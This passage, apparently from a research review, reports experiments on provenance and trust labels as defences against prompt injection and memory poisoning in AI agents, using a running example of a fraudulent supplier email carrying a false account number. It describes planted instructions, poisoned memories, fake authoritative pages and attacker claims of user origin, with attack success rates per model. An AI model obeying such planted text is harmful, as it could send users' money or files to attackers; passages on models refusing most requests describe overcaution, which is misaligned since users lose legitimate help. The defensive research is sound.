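| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0 of 94 |

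Labels alone cut the attack success rate to 0–1% on four models. The drop was large on Luna, Sonnet and Gemini, but Haiku's result is weak evidence that labels work, because only 2% of attacks on it succeeded without them. A filter that searched notes for suspicious keywords made no difference on any model.

When a model had both a trusted and an untrusted note in view and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. Llama accounted for 182 of these, so even Llama could read the labels. The failures came when the model had only untrusted notes about the detail it needed. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku then asked the user instead of acting, but Llama used the untrusted note almost every time, and Terra did so in about two-thirds of cases.

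Some requests were only for a draft, such as a payment sheet for the user to check later. Sonnet used untrusted notes in 74 of 156 drafts but never for a request that moved money or sent data. Luna used them in 77 of 109 drafts and 19 of 196 actions. These two models seem to have treated the label mostly as a limit on what they could do with a note. A company would probably want its assistant to handle a supplier's email the same way. Gemini didn't use untrusted notes even in drafts.

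With enforcement, every planted item failed on five of the models. On Llama, 4.7% succeeded, and in every case the simulated user had approved the false value. That user approved one bad request in ten. When Motwani raised the rate to one in two, 15.3% succeeded on Llama, and when the user never approved a bad request, none did. For the models that already declined to use untrusted notes, the approval rate made almost no difference, because the software rarely had to ask for approval.

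The enforced condition changed both what the agent could do and how the software merged notes, so the table doesn't show the effect of blocking alone. Some attacks in the labels condition probably succeeded because a merge had removed the trusted note that the model would otherwise have followed.

The planted texts were fixed and not adapted to the labels, so Motwani treats the success rates without enforcement as lower bounds. An attacker who knew about the labels might, for example, try to get the clerk to repeat the false number to the assistant, which would make it a trusted statement.

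### What labels cost when nobody attacks

Motwani ran everything again without the planted items. The table shows how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
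| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

All six models had the same 14% figure under enforcement because of how Motwani built the test. Each of the 15 true details from outside documents required one exchange with the user, the first time an action depended on it, which made 15 exchanges across 105 requests without an attacker. The software then stored the detail as the user's own statement and did not ask again. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many different outside details the agent relies on, not on how many requests it handles. A company that pays the same few suppliers every month would soon see few of these exchanges.

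Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user an open question. Llama never asked, so the software showed the user about 10 confirmation requests for every 100 tasks. Confirming is less work than answering a question, since the user only has to check a number already on the screen. Llama completed 96% of tasks if those completed after a confirmation count as successes.

Labels without enforcement hindered the more careful models more than enforcement did, because software merged trusted notes with untrusted ones. Suppose the printer really has changed banks, and its email leaves a note labelled untrusted in the assistant's memory. When the clerk requests a payment, the assistant sees the label and asks for the account number, which the clerk supplies. Software stores the clerk's answer as trusted, but at the next consolidation it merges the answer with the note from the email because both concern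 the same topic. The merged note takes the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date. A month later, the assistant sees an untrusted account number again and asks the clerk the same question.

With labels alone, users often had to repeat details they had already given. This accounted for 55 of the 130 exchanges with the user in Sonnet's runs, 80 of 155 in Gemini's and 54 of 129 in Haiku's. Under enforcement, which kept trusted and untrusted notes apart, the user never had to repeat an answer. The result supports keeping trust levels apart during consolidation, even in a system that has no other enforcement.

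Merging also made the agent lose details the user had given it when it was under attack. With labels alone, Sonnet couldn't find the detail it needed in 12% of requests, because the user's statement had merged with a planted one and then expired. With enforcement, this happened in 2%.

With labels alone, Llama scored well on convenience (93%), but only because it acted on untrusted notes, which also allowed two-thirds of the attacks to succeed.

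Motwani's simulated user always knew the right answer and gave it at once. A real clerk might have to ring the supplier, or might copy the number from the same fraudulent email. The software also marked every note from a session as untrusted if the agent had read an outside document during it, which probably made the labels more disruptive than necessary.

### Weaker and contrary results

In the conference talk *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Argha describes a warning to an agent that another agent wrote its stored context and that the context may be out of date. In controlled tests, the warning cut "one class of context contamination" from 88.8% to 33.3%. Argha's summary of the talk doesn't name the models, the number of trials or the method. It also doesn't report how often the agent still used legitimate context, so the warning may have discouraged it from using anything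 in memory, as the general warning in *When Memory Becomes Authority* did. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary", which seems fair given the 33.3% that remained.

A Princeton University blog post describes attacks on an agent that handles cryptocurrency. Tags around the input worked well when the hostile text was in the prompt, but did nothing when the attacker had already corrupted the agent's memory. As with laundered notes, the memory had lost the text's origin, and a tag couldn't restore it. Making the agent ask for confirmation hardly helped, because the agent offered the attacker's address as the default.

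According to Motwani, Kwon also found in access-control tests that a passive "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection. An instruction to distrust memory stopped wrong decisions, but only because the agent then passed every request to a human. Xu and colleagues had similar trouble with written cues on small models.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. With identically worded labels, GPT-5.5 acted on 1.4% of the forbidden claims and GPT-5.4 mini acted on 33.1%. Luna and Terra, both from OpenAI, differed about as sharply in how often they used untrusted notes, so the vendor is a poor guide to how a model will respond to labels. Training probably accounts for part of the gap, though neither experiment tested this. A company that relies on visible labels would need to test its own model and retest it after each update, since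 the model's response could change.

The form of the label matters too. The labels that worked best put each memory into a category and came with a rule for acting on it. Delimiters mark only where a passage begins and ends, without specifying how the model should treat it. A general warning doesn't distinguish between passages.

Naming the source in ordinary words had an intermediate effect, which depended on what the sentence implied about the user. When the memory described an outside suggestion about what the user might prefer, forbidden actions fell from 48% to 19%, probably because a suggestion is obviously not a decision. When it described a procedure from an outside source, they fell only from 59% to 54%. A category label with a rule brought both rates below 6%. Models seem to need an explicit statement that a claim can't justify an action, unless the wording already makes this clear.

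Another difference is whether the model has a better source to use or can ask for the information it needs. In Motwani's tests, a trusted note on the same subject was enough to make even Llama behave well. A company could apply this by including its supplier register in the prompt with any email about payments. When no trusted note exists, the option to ask a question serves a similar purpose. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, the models had no trusted source for the value in the forbidden cases, but their instructions invited them to ask for missing details. Six of the seven models nearly always declined to act on a correctly labelled claim. An agent that has to finish its task without asking anyone might do worse, but neither experiment tested one.

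Finally, some of the hostile texts gave orders and others made factual claims. The spotlighting experiments mostly used orders. Sonnet and Gemini resisted Motwani's planted orders even without labels, so every successful attack on those two models involved a false or contradictory detail. With labels, none of those attacks succeeded. For models like these, a label seems most useful against plain false statements, which give the model no other reason for suspicion. Nearly every attack on Llama succeeded, so a label had little existing resistance to add to.

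## Does a label change what a model believes?

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant only for the printer's account number, not for a payment. The assistant has no action to decline, and the email with the attacker's number contains no instruction to resist, so a label can protect the clerk only by changing the answer. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, changing the label on a false statement often changed the rate at which models repeated it, in one case by 84 percentage points. Few of these experiments used a label about trust, and fewer still checked how the same label affected a true statement.

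### The same text under different labels

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers keep the rest of the prompt fixed. They take a multiple-choice question, pick one wrong option, and insert a statement that this option is correct. Then they change only the words that introduce the statement or name its source. The adoption rate for a label *ℓ* is

adoption(*ℓ*) = (questions answered with the planted option under *ℓ*) / (all questions)

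A model may pick the planted option because it would have made that mistake anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, therefore also asked each question without the statement, and counted only the questions that the model answered correctly without it. This correction lowered GPT-5.4's adoption rate from 21.4% to 10.1%.

A model's rating of a source can change without affecting what the model does, so a test has to measure the model's answers. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) describes a test in which models rated a proposed answer as slightly more reliable when the prompt attributed it to them. When asked to correct wrong answers, the models corrected every one, whether the prompt attributed it to them or to another assistant.

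### "Reference", "Instruction" and "Example"

Developers often put a one-word heading in front of text they insert into a prompt. Zhu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, tested these headings on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with ten options per question. The inserted text gave a wrong answer, typically in the form "Reference: The answer is (B)", followed by the text of that option. The table shows how often each model gave the same wrong answer.

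| Model | Correct with nothing planted | Planted, no heading | "Instruction" | "Example" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 usually repeated an unlabeled false statement, even though it could answer most of the questions correctly on its own. Labeling the statement "Reference" raised the repetition rate to 80.2%, while "Evidence" left it about the same, at 71.6%. On Llama-3-8B, the invented label "Zorple" produced a rate of 88.4%, slightly higher than "Instruction" did, so on a small model the meaning of a label may matter less than its presence.

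The "Example" label probably works by suggesting that the statement belongs to some other question, and it doesn't indicate who wrote the text. It still had an effect when the statement inside it was labelled "Reference". In a test by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 adopted such statements 28.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for "Reference" alone. This is useful because an attacker can type "Reference:" into an email.

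The differences were much smaller when the false answer came in a short passage, which is closer to what a retrieval system supplies. GPT-5.5 then adopted 39.4% of the false answers under the label "Reference" and 23.2% under "Example". On arithmetic problems, where it could work out the answer, it never adopted the false one. An assistant can't work out an account number, so it doesn't have that protection. Zhu and colleagues planted only false statements, and "Example" might have reduced the adoption of true ones just as much.

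### Experts, students and track records

Ravikiran and Vohra told four models that someone had chosen a wrong option, and varied who that was. They used 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages. The models changed 41.1% of their correct answers when the wrong option was credited to a subject expert, and 12.5% when it was credited to "most people". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly reports that identical answers influenced models more when credited to human experts than to friends or other models, whether the answers were right or wrong.

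In another set of prompts, Ravikiran and Vohra stated how often the source was right. The table shows the share of each model's correct answers that changed to the planted one.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

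Some of these changes of mind are reasonable. If a source is right with probability *a* on questions with *n* options, and its errors fall evenly on the wrong ones, its choice should multiply the odds of the chosen option against any other by

*a*(*n* − 1) / (1 − *a*)

With ten options, the factor is 2.25 at 20% accuracy, 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. A model that considered the right answer twelve times as likely as the planted one should keep it at 20% and 50% but abandon it at 90%. Gemma's results roughly fit this pattern. Qwen hardly responded to the stated accuracy, so a label giving a source's track record would have little effect on it. Ravikiran and Vohra switched off extended reasoning where they could, and the models might use such figures better with it on.

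Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran a similar test on two small medical models that answer questions about scans. Each model first explained its answer. Another model then changed one clinical detail in the explanation, such as whether an abnormality was present, so that the text implied a different answer. They showed the altered text to the model that wrote the original, under four labels, and counted how often it gave the implied answer.

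| Text credited to | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier finding | 16.0% | 45.9% |
| "Evidence", with no author | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| A medical student | 24.0% | 42.5% |

LLaVA-Med responded alike to text attributed to a radiologist and text attributed to a student, and MedGemma responded only slightly differently. The label with the largest effect credited the text to LLaVA-Med itself, which made that model less likely to give the answer the text implied. But when Bhowal and Mahanta put the altered text, unlabelled, where the model's own reasoning normally goes, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 73.5% of the time. This is a good reason to keep retrieved text and old memories out of that part of a prompt. The models' original answers were often wrong and the altered text was occasionally right, so following it didn't always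 mean accepting a falsehood.

### The user's passage or the retrieved one

A document the user pastes in can also conflict with one the software retrieves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. They made a second copy of each passage, replaced the answer with a wrong name, date or number, and had a model reword the copy. They then put one version in the user's message and the other in the retrieved context. Across six models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the wrong version misled the model more often when it was in the user's message than when it was in the retrieved context, up to three times as often.

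They also asked five models to pick the more trustworthy passage. The models were right 49–59% of the time when the prompt identified the user's passage, and 50–74% when it didn't. Mistral, the most accurate without that information, fell from 73.8% to 57.5% with it. Either source could contain the error, so identifying the source couldn't help, and it seems to have lowered Mistral's accuracy.

Newer models don't always side with the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on questions where the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers. When the models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source if the prompt presented it as trustworthy. The user in this study only stated a belief, while the user in the experiment by Li and colleagues supplied a whole passage,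 so the two results don't prove that the older preference for the user has gone.

A false answer was particularly persuasive when a lookup tool returned it, but for most of the models it was nearly as persuasive when the user merely said the tool had returned it. An attacker could exploit this by claiming in an email to quote the company's supplier register.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models ranked sources by credibility in a consistent order, but repeating a claim could reverse their preference. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models could barely tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on popularity as on reliability.

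### Planted pages without labels

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tests search agents that have only the text of a page to judge it by. The researchers took 641 difficult questions that require several searches. For each one, they chose a wrong answer that another AI model had given and generated an authoritative-sounding page to support it. The agents ran on the two open-weight gpt-oss models, which have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters.

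When the researchers inserted the page directly into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer to about 80% of the questions. Accuracy fell from over 20% to nearly zero. The agents also searched less and reported more confidence, even when they had found nothing else to support the page.

In a more realistic test, the researchers added one such page per question to a collection of more than 100,000 clean documents. The larger agent gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. The attack still succeeded 18.5% of the time when each page supported only one fact from the question instead of answering it in full.

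These agents were wrong on nearly four-fifths of the questions before anyone planted a page, so they had little knowledge that could contradict it. Salesforce also sells protection for agents. The test didn't include provenance labels, and a simple "open web" label might not have helped, because in a real search it would apply to legitimate pages too.

### A one-person election site

A similar case occurred without an attacker before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In the Washington Post article *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, Duncan and Schaul (2026) reported on the Ballot Brief, a site about candidates that one man had built with AI agents. The Post asked chatbots for a voter guide for an address in each of the country's 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

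One of the site's errors was to credit Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated it. A companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), traced a wrong congressional district in a ChatGPT answer to another small site, whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop".

A trust label based on tampering wouldn't have caught these mistakes, because the pages were exactly what their owners had published. The missing information was that one person with AI tools is a weak authority on thousands of candidates. In *Where Truth Lies*, Chua (2026) argues that the chatbots selected sources for structure instead of reliability. Chua doubts that a list of approved sites could keep up with the web, and proposes that software run a fixed set of checks on each site, such as its age, staff and corrections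 policy, and record the results. That record could serve as an authority label.

After the Post told OpenAI about its findings, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited the Ballot Brief fell to 4%. OpenAI may have changed how it ranks sources. Ballotpedia, an established site with about 90 staff, had also been blocking ChatGPT by mistake and lifted the block at about the same time, so ChatGPT may have gained access to a better source. Claude began to cite the Ballot Brief more often over the same period.

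### When low trust hides the answer

One response to weak sources is to rank them lower, so that the model seldom sees them. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's company, using 120 questions whose answers were in long chat histories. Adding three plainly worded false memories per question, 1.2% of the store, reduced accuracy from 85% to 30%. A filter that was fairly good at catching hidden instructions rejected none of the 360 false memories.

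Aegis ranks memories by a weighted sum of several scores, mainly similarity to the question (weight *w*ₛ) and trust (weight *w*ₜ). Trusted memories score 0.7 for trust and untrusted ones 0. If the other scores are equal, an untrusted memory ranks higher only when its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

With the product's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, the threshold was 0.175. The false memories copied the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32. This was above the threshold, so the trust score had almost no effect. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the threshold to 0.544, and accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%.

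Karunanidhi then removed the false memories and marked the memories with the true answers as untrusted, as if they had come from a web page. Accuracy was 85.8% with the trust score switched off and 4.2% with the higher trust weight. At the higher weight, none of the memories needed to answer the 120 questions reached the model. The assistant declined to answer 96.2% of the time, which is safer than repeating a falsehood but doesn't help the user.

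Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited share of the retrieved text for untrusted memories, but hasn't built such a system. The limit would stop false memories from crowding out trusted ones, and a true answer from a weak source could still get through. But an attacker's memory could also get through in that share, so the model would still have to handle untrusted claims sensibly.

### The effect on true statements

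A label that makes a model doubt a source should also make it doubt the source's true statements, unless the model has another way to tell true statements from false ones. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, put a low-trust label on both true and false statements. Claude Opus 5 had to find an item's colour code or abstain. It received a record naming a code, which was correct in a third of cases. In one version, the record had ten extra fields, including a status of "unchecked".

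| Record | True codes accepted | False codes accepted | All codes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11 of 12 | 14 of 24 | 25 of 36 |
| Marked "unchecked" | 3 of 12 | 15 of 24 | 18 of 36 |

The small sample must explain why the label appears to have harmed only the true records, because the model was never given the correct codes and could not distinguish true records from false ones. The last column is a better guide. It shows a fall from 69% to 50%, which could also be chance. In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking codes against a reliable source. The model used the tool every time and answered all 144 questions correctly.

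When a model knows something about the subject, a weaker source label may reduce its acceptance of false statements more than its acceptance of true ones. Ravikiran and Vohra planted correct answers as well as wrong ones. Changing the source from an expert to "most people" cut the rate at which models chose the planted option from 52.4% to 25.6% when it was wrong, but only from 84.9% to 73.8% when it was right. However, "most people" isn't really a low-trust label, and the models' own knowledge probably protected many of the true answers, which it could not do for something like a supplier's account number.

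General reluctance to believe new information has a clearer drawback, which is that the model also rejects correct information. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus's low rate with users therefore seems to reflect general reluctance more than better judgement. Telling models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources. Singh's belief-based memory similarly had difficulty accepting true corrections from weak channels.

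### Reporting a claim with its source

The assistant can report the email's claim without accepting it. It could tell the clerk that the company's register has one account number and that an outside email of 12 November gives another, which nobody has confirmed. The clerk would then know that the printer may have changed banks, and would have a reason to ring the printer before paying in case the email is a fraud.

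Most of the experiments above can't measure answers like "one source says B, but I think it's C", because the model had to reply with a single option or code. A model that would have answered this way had to choose between B and C. Models can give such answers, as Shkolnikov found when the share of answers with attribution rose from 0% to 92%.

Labels can also interfere with a model's ability to attribute its answers to the right source. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding authorship information to documents changed the attribution quality of three models by 3–18%. The models could be biased towards documents labelled as written by people.

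The assistant should put the source and the reason for doubt in the same sentence as the claim, because a link alone isn't enough. ChatGPT did cite the Ballot Brief, but a voter can't tell from a citation that one person runs the site. Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots' warnings about possible errors often appeared below a long and partly wrong answer. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher they interviewed, thinks such disclaimers are of limited use.

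## Why do some models heed labels and others ignore them?

In Motwani's simulated back office, Claude Sonnet 5.5 heeded the same labels that Llama 4 Maverick mostly ignored. A model that ignores a label may have failed to register where a passage came from, or it may have registered the source and acted on the passage anyway, as Llama seems to have done. Researchers have looked for explanations in models' training, internal representations of text, architecture and general ability.

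### Training models to rank their sources

Chat models divide their input into roles, such as the developer's system prompt, the user's messages and tool output. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages and the model may use tool output as information but never follow instructions in it. Motwani cites their paper and Google's account of defending Gemini as evidence that vendors train models to give less privilege to text from tools. This could explain why most of the vendor-run models heeded the labels, but Motwani calls it only a plausible reason and didn't test it. It also doesn't explain why two OpenAI models, Luna and Terra, behaved so differently, unless OpenAI trained them differently.

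Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, does little to teach it to pay attention to sources. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* notes that developers commonly leave out each document's source, quality and topic. A model trained this way never sees a source label that would help it predict.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) suggests that this limits which labels a model can use. In its tests, models used provenance information 0% of the time unprompted and 3% when prompted. It predicts that such information won't help without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour). The paper bases this prediction on only three kinds of metadata and acknowledges that they aren't enough to validate it. The prediction also looks too broad, because the labels in *When Memory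 Becomes Authority* worked well on six of seven models that the researchers had not fine-tuned. The vendors' own fine-tuning may already have taught those models to use such labels.

Fine-tuning can make a model follow a tag reliably. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 and Llama on examples that carried a one-word tag. When the tag was "Reward", Qwen3 followed it about 97% of the time and Llama 99%. In a separate test with competing tags, Llama followed the one for correctness on 96.9% of items. The paper cautions that this second test measures competition between tags, not a preference for truth. A model trained to rely this heavily on a tag would presumably follow a wrong one too.

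Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, describe how to build training examples that teach a model to ignore planted instructions. They had Claude write short documents for various tasks, then a correct reply to each task from the clean document. They then inserted a hostile instruction at a random point in the document. Each instruction came with a "witness", a phrase that would appear in the reply only if the model had obeyed. The target reply stayed the same, so the model learned to respond as if the planted text were not there. The finished set had 24,079 examples with a planted instruction and 36,121 without one.

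In the printer's case, an example might contain an email about an invoice with an added order to forward the company's files. The target reply would summarise the invoice and leave out the order.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on this data. Attack success fell from 32.5% to 0.8% on new examples of the same kind. On three unfamiliar sets of attacks, it fell from 21.3% to 2.3%, from 24.1% to 8.6% and from 17.2% to 0.3%. The model's architecture was the same before and after, so the training must have caused the improvement.

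This is good evidence that training affects resistance to planted instructions, but weaker evidence about labels. The fine-tuned models weren't given labels showing where text came from, so they must have learned to resist from the wording and context. Their resistance didn't always extend to new attacks. Mistral-7B, another model with the same training, obeyed 0.3% of the familiar planted instructions but 17.8% of those in one unfamiliar set.

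### What a role tag changes inside the model

Role tags might work better than labels written in words because they use reserved tokens, which an attacker usually can't type. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much these tags affect a model's internal vectors.

They took ordinary web text and wrapped each passage in turn in the tags for five roles: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its replies. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one internal vector and estimates the role. The passages were identical across roles, so the probe could learn only what the tags had changed. For a token *t* with the internal vector *h*ₜ, they defined

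Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ)

and a matching "Toolness" for tool output.

The probes were applied to 200 real conversations on each of four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the users' messages were put inside tool tags, Userness stayed between 76% and 88% and Toolness never passed 20%, so the models still represented the text mostly as a user's, because it read like a user's. A model could also represent an email that says "please forward last month's invoices" as a user's text, whatever tag the software puts around it.

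Position also mattered. A similar score for system text fell steadily as the text came later in the prompt, and adding system tags did not change the score.

The probe's scores also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user were 24% of all templates, but they accounted for the entire top 5% by Userness. An attacker's false claim about where the command came from therefore affected the same internal measure as a genuine tag.

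The surrounding text could also have affected compliance in ways the probe didn't capture. Userness still predicted success after Ye and colleagues controlled for the role declared in each template. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

They conclude that current models resist attacks by recognising patterns memorised in training, not by perceiving who is speaking. Motwani's results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim. Showing labels to Sonnet changed how it handled plain account numbers, including genuine ones. Those contain no attack pattern to recognise, so Sonnet must have responded to the label. It may matter that Motwani's labels were words with a plain meaning, whereas a role tag means only what training has taught the model. The two studies also used different models.

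### A source the model can read but not use

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that smaller models do represent the difference between an instruction and data. The researchers put the same command after "Execute this request", which makes it an instruction, and after "Summarize this note", which makes it data. Half the prompts put the command in quotation marks. In the strictest test, the researchers trained a probe to tell the two roles apart and then reversed the link between quotation marks and role, so a probe that had learned only to spot the punctuation would have failed.

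The probe's score is how often it ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier using only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.508.

This is consistent with the results of Ye and colleagues, because the two teams tested different cues. Ye and colleagues used a role tag that conflicted with the style of the text. Yu and colleagues used a plain phrase that explained what to do with the text, which is closer to a written label with a rule. Models may heed such a phrase more than a bare tag, although no experiment has compared the two on the same model.

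In a second test, Yu and colleagues had Qwen choose between a weather tool and a calculator. At each layer, they took the part of the model's internal vector associated with role and swapped in the same part from a run in which the user wanted the other tool. The swap never changed the model's choice up to layer 16, but changed it in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. The model therefore held a readable signal about role several layers before changes to that part of the vector had much effect. The swap may also have carried information about the tool, so the effect may not come from role alone.

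The more telling test used attacks from the AgentDojo test suite. Shifting Qwen's vectors along the role direction left attack success close to its original 34.6%. Shifting them along a different direction, computed by comparing runs where attacks succeeded with runs where they failed, cut it to 21.2%. Llama's results were similar: attack success started at 32.5% and fell to 31.6% with the role direction and 19.5% with the other. In these models, representing a passage as data and declining to obey it seem to be partly separate. Llama 4 Maverick's behaviour in the back office is consistent with this, but nobody has examined its internal vectors in this way.

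A model that resists attacks through one channel may not resist them through another. An internal change that cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 85% to 15% did little against attacks through stored memory, which needed a separate change. A model that handles labelled web pages well could therefore mishandle labelled memories.

Yu and colleagues also probed a version of Qwen without instruction training. On identically formatted prompts, its role score was 0.912, compared with 0.948 for the trained version. Much of the distinction between roles may come from pretraining, and later training may mainly change how the model uses it, but Yu and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't show where the representation came from.

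### Building the origin into the network

A network could instead receive each token's origin through a separate input that no text can imitate. Ye and colleagues list several proposals that mark the role in each token's first vector, including one from 2025 by Zverev and colleagues. In an ordinary model, that vector is the same whoever wrote the word. Zhang and colleagues' Provenance-Aware Transformer also marks the role this way, and changes how the network passes information between tokens.

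Ordinary software gives every token a "ring" number. Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions, ring 1 for the model's own earlier output, ring 2 for the user's input and other trusted text, and ring 3 for untrusted outside text.

The network then adds an origin vector to each token's usual vector:

*x* = *E*(*t*) + *α* · *O*(*r*)

where *E*(*t*) is the vector for the token *t*, *O*(*r*) is the vector for its ring *r*, and *α* sets the strength of the origin signal. The word "you" now starts out differently in the developer's instructions and in the printer's email. The next step in the network rescales the vectors, which could drown out the origin, so the model learns *α* during training and can raise it.

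The third change affects attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from earlier ones. The network computes a score for every pair of tokens, and Zhang and colleagues add a term that depends only on the two rings:

score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the query vector of token *i*, *k*ⱼ is the key vector of token *j*, and *d* is their dimension. The table *B* has 16 entries and applies in every layer. Before the last stage of training, most entries are zero, but two have a large negative value, −*δ*, which applies when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted text.

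The network turns scores into weights with an exponential function, so subtracting *δ* from a token's score multiplies its weight, before the final rescaling, by *e*^(−*δ*). Zhang and colleagues don't give a value for *δ*, but a value of 10 would make the factor about 1 in 22,000. The penalty has to cover the user's tokens because a question typed after the email could otherwise absorb its contents and pass them into the answer.

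Training has two stages. In the first, the model is trained on 105,000 conversations, exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks so that it learns to use the new parts. Two extra terms in the training objective push the system and user origin vectors in different directions and make the system vector longer. The second stage uses the examples with planted instructions.

The table shows attack success on the largest set of unfamiliar attacks. The last column shows how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, preferred the new model's answers to the original's on 805 ordinary requests, after a correction for length. A score of 50% means the two models' answers were equally good.

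| Model | Original | Ordinary network, same kind of training | Provenance-aware network | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% | 42.7% |

On the other two unfamiliar sets, no attack succeeded against any of the four provenance-aware models. Fewer than 1% of familiar attacks succeeded against either kind of fine-tuned model, so the new design helped mainly against unfamiliar attacks. Written delimiters worked much less well on the same Llama model, where between 4% and 22% of the unfamiliar attacks succeeded.

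Zhang and colleagues also tested two automated attacks that used full access to Llama's weights to search for text that would defeat the defence. The attacks succeeded about half the time against the original model but less than 2% of the time against the new one. An attacker who writes an email cannot change the ring number that the software gives it.

After training, three of the models answered ordinary requests about as well as before, but Mistral did worse. The first stage of training was essential for preserving quality. Judges preferred models trained without it only 18–29% of the time, although omitting it hardly changed how often attacks succeeded.

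To find out which part protected the finished models, Zhang and colleagues switched off the attention penalties. On one unfamiliar set, attack success rose from zero to between 90% and 98%, higher than in the original models, even though the origin vectors were still there. This doesn't rule out origin vectors working by themselves, because these models had trained with the penalties in place and never had to depend on the vectors alone. But it shows that the finished models were safe because the penalties gave them little access to the untrusted text, not because they had learned to handle it safely.

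### When useful text carries the label

Blocking attention to text makes sense when the text contains nothing useful, and Zhang and colleagues mostly trained and tested on text of that kind. In their training examples and the matching test set, only the planted instruction was in ring 3, while the document around it was in ring 2 with the user's own words. The labels had already separated the attack from the material the model needed, which also tilts the comparison with delimiters in the labels' favour.

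Real software seldom has that much information. It can detect that the printer's email came from outside, so it would put the whole email in ring 3. The assistant would then have trouble seeing the invoice number and due date, along with any hostile order. An account number in the email would have little effect, whether it was true or false.

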